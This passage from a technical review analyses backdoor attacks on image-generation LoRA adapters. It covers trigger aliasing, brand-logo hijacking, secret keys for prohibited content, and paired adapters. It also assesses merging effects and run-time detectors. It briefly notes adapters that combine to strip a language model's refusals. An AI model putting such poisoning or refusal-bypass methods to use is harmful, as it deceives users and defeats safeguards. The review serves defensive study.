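But few people download an adapter that does not work. An adapter advertised for drawing a particular sports car has to draw that car well, and any backdoor has to fit into the same few matrices. Lyu and colleagues (CVPR, a computer vision conference, 2026) found that training an adapter on a mixture of pictures that matched their captions and pictures that did not almost never produced a working backdoor. Their own method, MasqLoRA (short for Masquerade-LoRA), produced a backdoor that worked in nearly every image.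 They mainly tested it on the "cool car" example described above, with a car as the adapter's advertised subject and a cat, a dog or a plane as the target.

### Why similar phrases conflict

The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors because the phrases mean similar things. Normally this is useful, since the denoising network should draw similar pictures for both. But it interferes with the backdoor, which has to produce a car for "car" and a cat for "cool car". Lyu and colleagues call this problem semantic conflict.

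Two short vectors show the problem. Suppose the encoder turns the phrases into

$$u_{\text{car}}=(1,\;0),\qquad u_{\text{cool}}=(0.98,\;0.20)$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Suppose also that the adapter has rank 1, so that its matrix $A$ is a single row $a$ and reduces each phrase to one number, $a\cdot u$. A score of +1 means "draw a car" and −1 means "draw a cat". Training starts from $a=(0,0)$. The car pictures move $a$ in the direction of $u_{\text{car}}$, and the mismatched cat pictures move it in the direction opposite to $u_{\text{cool}}$. If both count equally, the first step is proportional to

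$$(1,\;0)-(0.98,\;0.20)=(0.02,\;-0.20)$$

The two pulls almost cancel, and what remains is only about a fifth as long as either of them.

A solution does exist. With $a=(1,-9.9)$, "car" scores 1 and "cool car" scores 0.98 − 1.98 = −1. But this puts a very large weight on the small difference between the phrases, and the weight affects other phrases too. If the vector for "nice car" were (0.99, 0.10), it would score 0, halfway between a car and a cat. A similar limit applies to any linear update $\Delta W$ and any two inputs $u$ and $v$:

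$$\|\Delta W u-\Delta W v\|\le\|\Delta W\|\,\|u-v\|$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|$ is the largest factor by which the update can stretch a vector. The closer two phrases are, the larger the update must be to separate them.

Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which lets broad, gradual changes through and blocks sharp, local ones. The example supports this explanation only in part, because even a rank-1 update can separate two phrases. The difficulty is in finding that update through training and in separating the phrases without affecting neighbouring ones.

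### Making the trigger an alias

MasqLoRA deals with the conflict in the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the denoising network. Its adapter changes both networks, and training pulls the encoded trigger towards the base model's encoding of the target and away from that of the ordinary phrase. The goal is

$$T_{\theta+\Delta}(\text{“cool car”})\approx T_{\theta}(\text{“cat”})$$

where $T$ is the text encoder, $\theta$ its original weights and $\Delta$ the adapter's changes. "Cool car" becomes an alias for "cat". The denoising network no longer has to draw a cat in response to something that resembles a car, because it receives roughly the encoding of "cat" and already knows how to draw cats. In the two-vector example, moving "cool car" to (0, 1) would let the modest row $a=(1,-1)$ give both phrases the right score.

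The encoder still has to tell the phrases apart, which is probably manageable because only one contains the token "cool" and training gives the encoder a specific target for that phrase. MasqLoRA also weights the mismatched pictures more heavily at the noisiest steps, which determine an image's overall layout.

*Rickrolling the Artist* had already used the alias idea in 2022, on a complete text encoder. MasqLoRA was also not the first backdoor in an image adapter, although Lyu and colleagues describe it that way in their abstract. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers, from 2023 and 2025, that planted backdoors with low-rank adapters.

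### What MasqLoRA achieved

To check the advertised function, Lyu and colleagues also generated 5,000 images per target from the prompt "a photo of a car". The table shows averages over the three targets. The naively poisoned adapter learned from mismatched pictures without the alias. Lyu and colleagues multiply the CLIP score by 100. FID and LPIPS compare each adapter with one trained without a backdoor. LPIPS measures how different two images look, here for pairs made from the same prompt and starting noise, and a lower value means the images are more alike.

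| Base model and adapter | Attack success rate | CLIP score, ordinary prompt | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, no backdoor | 0% | 32.36 | – | – |
| SD 1.5, naively poisoned | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15.54 | 0.117 |
| SD 1.5, MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 31.42 | 15.97 | 0.118 |
| SDXL, no backdoor | 0% | 32.61 | – | – |
| SDXL, naively poisoned | 4.9% | 32.31 | 15.49 | 0.114 |
| SDXL, MasqLoRA | 99.6% | 32.01 | 15.79 | 0.117 |

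By these measures, the adapter still does its advertised job. The backdoor lowers the CLIP score by about 3% on SD 1.5 and 2% on SDXL, and the adapter's ordinary images differ from the clean adapter's about as much as the naively poisoned adapter's do. However, all the ordinary images came from one short prompt.

Adapters that teach an art style were harder to poison. Lyu and colleagues combined six styles with six kinds of prohibited content, and success rates ranged from 75% to 88% and averaged 81%. They conclude that the ordinary images were not noticeably worse, but readers cannot check this because their table has no scores for clean style adapters.

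The contrast between 5.4% and 99.8% is the main evidence for semantic conflict, but it does not show that low rank is the cause. About 30% of the training pictures were mismatched. In Huang and colleagues' dilution test, described above, two mismatched pictures out of six gave the existing-token attack a success rate of only 1% or 2%, even though that attack retrained the whole denoising network. The matched pictures may therefore have outweighed the mismatched ones in both experiments, regardless of rank. The naively poisoned adapter on SD 1.5 also had fewer parameters than MasqLoRA's, 15 million against 28 million.

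In a better test of the alias, Lyu and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of MasqLoRA. The success rate was again low, so the alias clearly matters. To isolate the effect of rank, they would also have needed to train the full weights on the same pictures, but they report no such run.

### Effects on neighbouring phrases

An alias can affect prompts that don't contain its trigger. When Lyu and colleagues gave the alias too much weight in training, the prompt "car" also began to produce cats. They chose a weight that avoided this for the prompts they tested, but their main figures cover only "car" and "cool car", not prompts such as "nice car" or "cool jacket".

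Liu and Zhang built 240 MasqLoRA adapters on SD 1.5, using six triggers and six targets for each of the two versions, object and style. They report that the adapters worked well on both clean and triggered prompts, but give no success rates. The vocabulary entries to which each adapter responded most strongly included the trigger and entries close to it in spelling or meaning, as "fashionable" is to "fashion". In their image tests, most fragments and neighbours of a trigger also activated the backdoor. They don't say how often, but the finding fits the two-vector example, in which a nearby phrase could not keep its full meaning.

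Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, reach a similar conclusion about backdoors in text encoders generally. They describe these backdoors as low-rank distortions centred on the target, which spread to prompts with related meanings even when the trigger is absent. Researchers usually measure trigger activation and image quality, and these tests can miss the distortion.

The spread makes users more likely to trigger the backdoor by accident and makes it more likely that somebody will find it. MasqLoRA's triggers are easy to notice even without this spread, because many people who download a car adapter will eventually ask for a "cool car", and they will notice if they get a cat almost every time. The attack would be better hidden if the target were a plausible response to the prompt.

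### Results on other base models

In a later test on SDXL, *LoRango* reports that MasqLoRA still succeeded in 90.3% of 3,000 images, down from the 99.6% originally reported. The gap is too large to be sampling error. The two tests may have used different targets, and, as with the other reruns, the researchers had little incentive to get the best results from a rival attack.

The backdoor mostly failed on newer models. *LoRango* reports a success rate of 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX, a more recent image model with a different kind of denoising network. Each rate comes from only 20 images, so both are imprecise. Four successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, which is still far below the results on SDXL.

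Newer models can also be vulnerable to aliases. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders instead of one, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested which of them an attacker has to alter. Their method, MELT, trains low-rank adapters on the encoders alone, so that a prompt containing the trigger receives the encoding of a hidden target prompt.

| What the backdoor changes | Encoders altered | Success with adapters | Success with all three encoders fully retrained |
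|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Style | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| An action between two things | 2 | 77% | 76% |
| The whole scene | 3 | 99% | 97.8% |

The largest set of adapters had 11.4 million parameters, about 0.2% of the 5.6 billion in the three encoders. Full retraining worked hardly better than adapters, which is further evidence that low rank is not a serious obstacle once training uses an alias. The scores for ordinary images also barely changed. With the one-object backdoor, for instance, FID was 24.8, compared with 24.5 for the clean model.

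MELT had an easier task than MasqLoRA, however. Its trigger was a character that looks like an ordinary letter but has a different code, so the encoder received different tokens from those in the clean prompt. Users rarely type such a character by chance, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues assume that somebody inserts it, for example in a prompt that the user copies from elsewhere. Their results show that an alias in a small adapter can work on Stable Diffusion 3, but leave open whether an everyday phrase such as "cool car" would work equally well there.

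### Tying a common word to a brand

*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer security conference CCS, studies targets that are easier to overlook. Its attack, PoisonLoRA, turns a popular adapter into a version that looks the same to users but contains a backdoor. The attack has two types, which differ mainly in who activates the backdoor.

In the first type, concept hijacking, the attacker ties a common word to content that serves their interests, so users activate the backdoor without knowing it. In one scenario, the word "sportswear" adds a Nike logo to the picture. In the other, a common adjective adds a misleading web address. The address is not clickable, but a curious user might type it into a browser. In the second type, task injection, a secret key unlocks prohibited content, either sexual or bloody. The attacker could sell the key to people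 who want such images, while everyone else uses the adapter for its advertised style.

Both types alter only the denoising network, so neither relies on an alias in the text encoder. In concept hijacking, the new adapter is trained to match the original's noise estimates on ordinary prompts, much as BadT2I uses a clean copy of the model as a teacher. On prompts with the common word, it should reproduce pictures that contain the logo or the address. The conflict is milder than with "cool car" because the target does not replace what the user requested. For example, a user who asks for an athlete in sportswear still gets one, with a logo on the shirt.

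Chen, Li and colleagues attacked five adapters in each scenario and judged success on 500 images per setting. They tested each trigger alone and together with the adapter's identifier, the published word that calls up its style. The table gives the range over the five adapters. Accidental activation is the share of images that show the target when the prompt has no trigger, minus the same share for the original adapter.

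| Target | Trigger with identifier | Trigger alone | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading link | 86–98% | 11–89% | 0–2% |
| Brand logo | 91–96% | 91–94% | 0–6% |
| Sexual content | 48–97% | 85–99% | 0–6% |
| Bloody content | 28–99% | 90–100% | 0% |

The first column matters most for concept hijacking, because people who load an adapter usually want its style and include the identifier. It averages 93% for both the link and the logo. The second column is relevant to prohibited content, because a person with the secret key does not need the identifier. It averages 89% for sexual images and 97% for bloody images.

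The style and the backdoor sometimes interacted. In one adapter, the misleading link appeared in 98% of images with the identifier but only 11% without it. In another, adding the identifier to the secret key reduced the share of bloody images from 98% to 28%. A tester who tried the right trigger in only one kind of prompt could therefore badly underestimate how often the backdoor works.

The rates of accidental activation are less precise than the success rates. They are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 images. Even if none of the 50 images shows the target, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which for a popular adapter would mean many unrequested logos.

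The logo scenario also started from an association that nobody had planted. Without any adapter, the base model drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of images for prompts with "sportswear", and with the five clean adapters the rate was between 4.4% and 11%. The attack raised it to more than 90%. An attacker could plausibly call any single logo a quirk of the model, as Chen, Li and colleagues point out, but such a high rate over many images is much harder to explain that way.

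### How well the hijacked adapters still work

On prompts without the identifier, the poisoned adapters followed the text as well as the originals did, with CLIP scores between 98% and 103% of the original score. Scores varied more when the prompt included the identifier, as it does in normal use. Most stayed close to the original, but the adapters with a hidden key for bloody content lost between 8% and 18%. MasqLoRA's loss was smaller, at about 3%. An adapter that loses 18% is clearly doing its advertised job less well, though Chen, Li and colleagues consider the changes acceptable.

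People did not seem to mind the poisoned adapters, which carried the logo or the link. In blind comparisons of images made from the same prompt, evaluators preferred the poisoned adapter's image 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the adapter, which is roughly the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

The misleading link's success rate was near zero at rank 4, rose above 95% at rank 32, and then levelled off. The logo also appeared more reliably as the rank increased, while the quality measures stayed about the same. MasqLoRA reached near-perfect success at a lower rank, perhaps because an alias only redirects the model to something it can already draw, whereas a particular web address is new to the model and the adapter has to store its exact appearance.

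The link also appeared more often with more training pictures, rising from fewer than 30% of images with five pictures to nearly all of them with 15. The logo needed about 10 to 15 pictures. Huang and colleagues used only four to six, but a hobbyist could still collect 15 in an afternoon. A small file or training set therefore doesn't by itself show that an adapter is safe, although the very lowest ranks seem to leave little room for a detailed target.

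### Weak baselines and narrow tests

Chen, Li and colleagues compared PoisonLoRA with seven other attacks. In one set of tests, PoisonLoRA succeeded in 87% to 97% of images, and none of the others exceeded 7.4%. For the logo, the other attacks succeeded in 3.2% to 7.4% of images, no more often than clean adapters produce it by accident.

This is a poor measure of what simpler attacks can do. Most of them were designed for complete image models, and one came from research on language models. Chen, Li and colleagues adapted them to LoRA and trained each on 50 pictures, a fifth of which contained the target. They say this share is much higher than in the original work. That may be true of attacks that slip a few bad pictures into a huge collection, but Huang and colleagues' existing-token attack normally uses only mismatched pictures. The adapted version succeeded in at most 3.2% of images,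 as one would have expected from Huang and colleagues' own dilution test. An attacker who didn't care whether the adapter did its advertised job could use a larger share of target pictures and might do much better.

The automated judges are a smaller concern. Chen, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and a separate nudity detector. Compared with human labels for 500 images, these wrongly detected the target in at most 2% of cases but missed 14% of the sexual images. People then relabelled the images GPT-4o had rejected but only skimmed those it had accepted, so corrections were more likely to raise the success rate than lower it, though the effect is probably slight because there were so few false alarms. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main test, it only had to recognise a cat, a dog or a plane in place of a car. With the style adapters,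 it had to judge whether images showed prohibited content such as violence or horror, a less clear-cut task.

The narrow choice of targets matters more. The success rates for PoisonLoRA cover only one brand, one web address and two secret keys, and all the base models belong to the SD 1.5 family. Liu and Zhang rebuilt this attack too, again as 240 adapters with six triggers and six targets for each type. They say these adapters worked, so the original results are less likely to have depended on a lucky choice of word or logo, but here too they give no success rates.

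Liu and Zhang also tried two secret keys on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two newer image models. For one key, the adapter also responded unusually strongly to more than 900 neighbouring vocabulary entries. They measured this response in the weights and did not test how many of those entries unlock the hidden content. If many do, the low rates of accidental activation on SD 1.5 may not carry over to newer models.

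## Do hidden associations survive when adapters are combined?

People rarely use an adapter as its publisher tested it. They change its strength, load several adapters at once, merge adapters into a new file, and apply them to base models other than the ones they were trained on. Chen, Li and colleagues, who developed PoisonLoRA, point out that some users upload the merged file as a new adapter. In 2025, a search for "lora merge" on CivitAI returned 20,802 results. Unless the uploader lists the source adapters, the next user cannot tell whose adapters the file contains.

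These habits all change the weights that a backdoor depends on. They can weaken the backdoor or leave it intact, and in one recent attack, loading two adapters together activates it.

### What a merge does to the weights

An adapter's strength is a factor that multiplies its update, usually between 0 and 1. When a user combines $N$ adapters, a weight matrix $W_0$ in the base model becomes

$$\hat{W}=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iB_iA_i$$

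where $B_iA_i$ is the update from adapter $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. Loading several adapters and merging them in this way give the same weights, provided the strengths are the same.

Some people add the adapters at full strength, so that every $w_i$ is 1, while others average them, so that the strengths add up to 1. *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) notes that averaging reduces each adapter's share of the total, which weakens its distinctive characteristics. Averaging also weakens any hidden association the adapter carries.

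For example, suppose a logo appears in the picture if and only if an internal score exceeds 1. When the prompt contains the trigger, a poisoned adapter at full strength adds 3 to the score. A clean adapter happens to lower it by 0.4.

| Combination | Score | Logo? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean adapter, added | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | Yes |
| Poisoned and clean adapter, averaged | 2.6 / 2 = 1.3 | Yes |
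| Poisoned and three such clean adapters, averaged | (3 − 1.2) / 4 = 0.45 | No |
| The same average, loaded at strength 3 | 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 | Yes |

In the third row, the merge has weakened the association enough that the logo no longer appears, but the association is still in the file. A user who finds the merged styles too faint may turn up the strength and bring the logo back.

Other ways of merging dilute an adapter more. If a tool averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices of two adapters separately and then multiplies the averages, the result contains only a quarter of each original update, plus products of one adapter's $B$ and the other's $A$.

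Real adapters also interfere with one another in ways that a single score cannot capture. *LILAC* (2026) reports that independently trained adapters are not orthogonal (their updates overlap), and that merged models mix up people's identities and styles. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the updates add linearly, but their combined effect on the image is nonlinear because the network has many layers. We can therefore calculate the merged weights exactly from the formula, but we need experiments to find out what happens to a backdoor.

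Some software combines adapters without simply adding them together. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) describes methods that confine each adapter to one region of the image or adjust its contribution at every denoising step. The adapter backdoor studies below report no tests with these methods.

### Changing the strength or the base model

Chen, Li and colleagues tested their poisoned adapters at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5. The table gives the range of success rates across four adapters for the misleading link and the sexual content, and across five for the logo and the bloody content. The rates are again multiples of 2%, which suggests that they used 50 images per setting.

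| Target | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading link | 0% | 4–90% | 98–100% |
| Brand logo | 32–54% | 62–90% | 90–98% |
| Sexual content | 2–24% | 66–88% | 80–98% |
| Bloody content | 8–30% | 76–88% | 94–100% |

The link behaves much like the score in the example. It has no effect at half strength and works almost every time at full strength. The logo fades more gradually, perhaps because the base model already tends to draw it on sportswear.

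Some backdoors became less reliable at high strength, although Chen, Li and colleagues describe success as rising steadily with strength. Even in the adapter they plot, the link's success rate fell from 98% at strength 1.0 to 86% at 1.5. Another adapter's success rate for bloody content dropped much further, to 6% at strength 1.5. High strength also made some backdoors conspicuous. At strength 1.5, one adapter put the link into 66% of images even when the prompt had no trigger, and another did so in 28%. Most users probably stay closer to the publisher's recommended strength, where accidental activation was rare in this test.

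An adapter can also work on a base model that its maker never used. Hobbyists have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 into many variants, whose weight matrices have the same shapes and presumably similar values. Chen, Li and colleagues trained their adapters on one variant, DreamShaper, and tested them on seven others with the image generators on CivitAI and LibLib, a Chinese sharing site. With 100 images per setting, the logo appeared in 83% to 100% of triggered images and the link in 87% to 100%. These results apply to close relatives of the original base model. An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not fit SDXL, whose matrices have different shapes.

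The logo also appeared without the trigger more often on these sites than in the researchers' own tests. On DreamShaper, this happened in 7% of images on CivitAI and 18% on LibLib. The rate also varied with the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step, ranging from 8% to 27% across five samplers on the two sites. At the highest rate, users would probably notice the unrequested Nike logo.

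### Merging a poisoned adapter with clean ones

In the merging test, Chen, Li and colleagues combined a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean adapter for a different style.

| Weights, poisoned : clean | Link, trigger with the poisoned adapter's identifier | Link, trigger alone | Sexual content, secret key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 98.6% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 97.6% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
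| 1 : 1.5 | 75.2% | 29.4% | 46.4% |

The link survived best when the prompt included the oil-painting identifier, as it usually would if the user wanted that style. When the clean adapter had the larger weight, dropping the identifier cut the success rate from 75.2% to 29.4%.

Chen, Li and colleagues do not say whether they added the adapters or averaged them, but they almost certainly added them, with the poisoned one at full strength throughout. In the strength test, the same oil-painting adapter never produced the link on its own at strength 0.5 or 0.6. A 1:1 average would have reduced its strength to 0.5, yet the link appeared in 97.6% of images. If the adapters were added, the lower rates in the last row come from interference by the clean adapter rather than dilution.

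They then simulated a chain of remixes by merging a poisoned adapter with a clean one, merging the result with another clean adapter, and so on up to a fifth merge. The logo and the link both appeared in all 100 triggered images at every stage they report, from the second merge to the fifth. Accidental logos appeared in 7% of images after two merges, 14% after three, and none after four or five.

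The merges used an "equal merge ratio", which is ambiguous here too. If every merge had averaged the current file with a new adapter, the poisoned adapter's strength would have halved each time, falling to 1/32 after five merges. The backdoor would be very unlikely to have survived that, so the adapters were probably simply added together here too. The perfect scores show that clean adapters did not suppress the backdoor, but they are little evidence of what happens when users average adapters.

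Chen, Li and colleagues compare this chain to the spread of a virus. However, they carried out every merge themselves, kept the poisoned files private and deleted them afterwards, so they did not observe a backdoor spreading among users. In a separate pilot, harmless lookalikes of popular adapters received more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. This shows that strangers will download such files, but not how many go on to merge them and share the result.

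Evidence from whole models suggests that averaging often removes a backdoor. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of diffusion models that generate images without a prompt. One or both models in each pair had a backdoor. In 10 of 14 cases, the averaged model never produced the target, and in another it did so in 0.2% of images. The backdoor survived in the other three cases, with success rates of 48% to 100%. These were three of the four cases that used BadMerging, an attack designed to withstand merging.

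The two backdoors that survived with 100% success would have been hard to hide, because the merged model's ordinary images had an FID of about 430 (lower is better), compared with 46 to 50 for the other attacks on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as a success only if it closely matched one fixed target picture, so their test could miss a weakened backdoor that still affected the image. Their results give reason to doubt that backdoors generally survive averaging, but they did not test adapters, so the study doesn't show how often adapter backdoors survive.

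### Stacking several poisoned adapters

Lyu and colleagues tested several MasqLoRA adapters loaded together on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Object backdoors replace one object with another, such as a car with a cat, and style backdoors add prohibited content to an art style.

| Adapters loaded | Object backdoors, success | Object backdoors, CLIP score | Style backdoors, success | Style backdoors, CLIP score |
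|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The object backdoors lost about 8 percentage points and the style backdoors about 16. Lyu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to conflicts between the style adapters. This makes sense, because a style affects the whole picture, while an object backdoor mostly affects how the model interprets one phrase.

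CLIP scores for ordinary prompts also fell, by about 13% with four object adapters and 24% with four style adapters. Users who noticed that their images matched the prompt less closely might well remove an adapter or reduce its strength. Four clean adapters might have lowered the scores just as much, but Lyu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Every adapter in the stack contained a backdoor, so the test shows that several backdoors can work side by side. A typical user is more likely to load one poisoned adapter with several clean ones, and PoisonLoRA's merging tests are more relevant to that case.

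### Two adapters that work only as a pair

In all these experiments, one file already contains the complete backdoor, and combining adapters can only strengthen or weaken it. *LoRango*, published in September 2026, splits a backdoor between two adapters. Each works as advertised when loaded alone, but loading both redirects the image to a target the user did not request. The prompt needs no special word, because the second adapter acts as the trigger. Earlier in 2026, Ding's *Colluding LoRA* showed a similar effect in language models, where adapters that looked harmless individually stopped a model from refusing requests when combined.

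This is possible because a neural network is nonlinear. Suppose one part of the network outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If each adapter adds 0.8 to the input, neither has any effect alone. Together they add 1.6, and the output is 0.6. For a function $f$ and two changes $s$ and $p$, the part of the response that comes only from the combination is

$$f(s+p)-f(s)-f(p)+f(0)$$

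In the example, this quantity is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6. For a linear function it is always zero, so the adapters' combined effect could be predicted by testing each one separately. In a real network it can be large even when each adapter has a negligible effect on its own.

The success rates below come from 3,000 images per setting, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Base model | First adapter alone | Second adapter alone | Both together |
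|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 97.9% |
| SDXL | 2.8% | 3.4% | 98.7% |

A tester who generated 100 images with a single poisoned adapter could expect three to five to show the target. Clean versions of the adapters never produced it, so the poisoned ones are not completely inactive on their own. Those few images might raise suspicion, but a tester who didn't know what to look for could dismiss them as odd pictures.

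The backdoor was also specific to its pair. *LoRango* reports that with four matched pairs, mismatched combinations activated the target in 0.5% of 1,200 cases. With eight pairs, mismatched combinations never activated it in 5,600 cases, although the individual adapters altered ordinary images more. This selectivity makes the backdoor harder to find by chance, but the attack also depends on somebody loading the right two files. The paper doesn't estimate how often users would do that.

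Unrelated adapters did not reliably disrupt the pair. The researchers tested pairs that changed the subject, style, material or structure of the scene, each with 100 images. With four extra adapters loaded, the subject, material and structure pairs succeeded in 95% to 99% of images. The style pair was the most sensitive, and its success rate fell from 98% to 87%. Extra adapters sometimes strengthened the effect. With one unrelated adapter loaded, the structure pair moved images 35% further towards the target, as measured by CLIP, than it did alone. The pairs also worked in 95% to 100% of images on RealVisXL, a variant of SDXL, without retraining.

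The results for newer kinds of model are much less precise. The pair succeeded in 19 of 20 images on Stable Diffusion 3, compatible with a true rate of about 75% to almost 100%, and in 16 of 20 on FLUX, compatible with about 56% to 94%. The effect is therefore not limited to the older type of denoising network, and it can work where MasqLoRA mostly failed. But these results do not show that the same files can move from one type of network to another, as they can from SDXL to RealVisXL.

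### How many pairs would a tester have to check?

A site that wanted to find such pairs by generating images would have to test combinations as well as individual files. A library of $n$ adapters contains

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. For 10,000 adapters, that is 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. With 20 images for each, testing individual adapters takes 200,000 images and testing pairs takes almost a billion. If a graphics card produced one image per second, the first job would take a little over two days and the second almost 32 years. A large company could divide the work among hundreds of cards, but each new upload would add as many pairs as there were adapters already in the library. If a backdoor needed three adapters, there would be about 167 billion combinations.

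These pairs usually still worked when loaded with four unrelated adapters, so a tester could somewhat reduce the number of tests by loading six adapters at once, which covers 15 pairs. Even with the best possible grouping, the library would still need more than 3.3 million groups. The images would also be harder to judge, since six adapters can distort a picture even without a backdoor.

Real libraries can be far larger. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a case study by Runpod, a cloud computing company, which reports that CivitAI trained 868,069 adapters per month. One month's adapters would form about 377 billion pairs, although many pairs could not work together because their adapters were made for different base models. A site could instead test only the pairs that people often load together. But it would need to know which adapters its users combine, and many users generate their images on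 their own computers.

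## Can a backdoor be detected while the model is generating images, and removed?

Testing adapters in advance requires guessing which prompts and combinations to try. A run-time detector checks each prompt when somebody uses it, so it only has to detect the effect of a trigger rather than search for the trigger itself. However, it must examine every request, and almost all of them are harmless.

Most detectors look for signs that one part of a prompt is overriding the rest. Normally, each word in "a cool car outside a bakery" contributes something to the picture. If a backdoor makes "cool car" produce a cat, the phrase pushes the image towards a cat whatever the other words are. This effect can show up in the network's attention, neuron activations or noise estimates, or in the finished picture.

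Some of these signs are visible only to people who have the model's weights and can record its internal calculations. A hobbyist running a downloaded model has this access, but a customer of an online image service usually sees only the images.

### Attention maps and neuron activity

T2IShield (2024) examines the cross-attention layers, where the attention weights for each token form a map of where that token influences the image. With a clean prompt, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is, and the map for "snow" is strongest on the ground. A trigger can make the maps of all the tokens look alike, an effect called assimilation.

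The simpler of T2IShield's two tests averages each token's map over the denoising steps and measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\right\|_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the averaged map for token $i$, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of all the maps, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Suppose an image has only two positions. If one token's map is (0.9, 0.1) and another's is (0.1, 0.9), then $F$ is about 0.57. If the maps are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), $F$ is about 0.07, and T2IShield would flag the prompt. Its second test uses the maps' covariances to compare their structure in more detail. Both tests need full access and a complete run of the denoising process.

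Only some backdoors cause assimilation. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found uniform maps when a backdoor replaced the whole image with a fixed picture. When EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat, the maps of the individual words stayed distinct. When a backdoor swaps one object, the other words still affect the image as usual, so T2IShield has much less to detect.

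T2IShield can be applied to latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed latent instead of the image itself. It needs cross-attention maps, which these models have, and Lin and colleagues ran it on one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chen, Li and colleagues, who developed PoisonLoRA, are therefore incorrect in stating that it applies only to pixel-level diffusion. Users could try it on PoisonLoRA's adapters too, although the results on object replacement give little reason to expect it to work well.

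NaviT2I, from 2025, masks the tokens of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the network's neuron activity changes. Masking a trigger should have a much larger effect than masking an ordinary word, such as "bed" in "a dog on a bed". The method adjusts for how much each masking changes the prompt's meaning, because removing an important ordinary word should also make a difference. It flags the prompt if one token stands out more than tokens do in clean prompts.

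NaviT2I also needs full access, but it examines only the first denoising step. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts its computation at the equivalent of about seven denoising steps per prompt, compared with 50 for T2IShield. Longer prompts require more computation because they have more tokens to mask.

### Disturbing the attention on purpose

These signals weaken when the trigger is a natural part of the sentence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, therefore disturb the network deliberately and observe how it reacts. Their method, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

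$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A factor $\lambda$ below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the strongest ones. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with scores 2 and 0. The first normally receives 88% of the attention, which falls to 60% with $\lambda=0.2$ and rises to almost 100% with $\lambda=7$. If the first token in another prompt scores 8 instead, it already receives almost 100%. Setting $\lambda=0.2$ reduces this to 83%, while $\lambda=7$ barely changes it. The same factor therefore affects the two prompts differently.

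SET records the squared change in the attention output for several factors, layers and early denoising steps. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, compresses each prompt's numbers into a point. The points for clean prompts should form a cluster, and SET flags any prompt whose point falls outside it.

Li, Li and colleagues tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against five attacks, none of which used personalisation. Half of the 1,000 test prompts contained a trigger. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50%. SET averaged 95.1%, and the best earlier method averaged 86.0%.

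Its accuracy, the share of prompts it classifies correctly, was lower, at 84.8%. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, AUROC was 92.9% but accuracy was only 64.9%. The suspicion scores separated the prompts well, but the boundary SET learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place. A user without known triggered prompts cannot easily correct this.

The method also looks fragile. SET's AUROC was 95.1% when it learned its cluster from 1,000 clean prompts, but it fell to 61.8% with 800 prompts and to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing, with 1,200. Using seven denoising steps instead of five reduced it from 95.1% to 68.3%. A dependable detector should not fail when given more clean examples, so the 95.1% result probably depends a good deal on settings that happened to suit these tests.

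A theorem in the paper gives limited reassurance. It shows that triggered and clean prompts respond differently on average if their sensitivities to scaling differ, which is close to assuming what a user would want it to prove. It also covers only scaling factors close to 1, while SET's factors range from 0.2 to 20.

Li, Li and colleagues report neither a false positive rate nor a running time. One normal pass and five disturbed passes, each of five steps, would add about 30 denoising steps per prompt beyond those that generate the image.

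### Jumps in the noise estimates

Backdoor Sentinel needs less access. A company that runs an image service gives an auditor a log of the model's noise estimates but keeps the weights private. The auditor compares the estimates at neighbouring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\left(\hat{\epsilon}_t(c),\,\hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}(c)\right)$$

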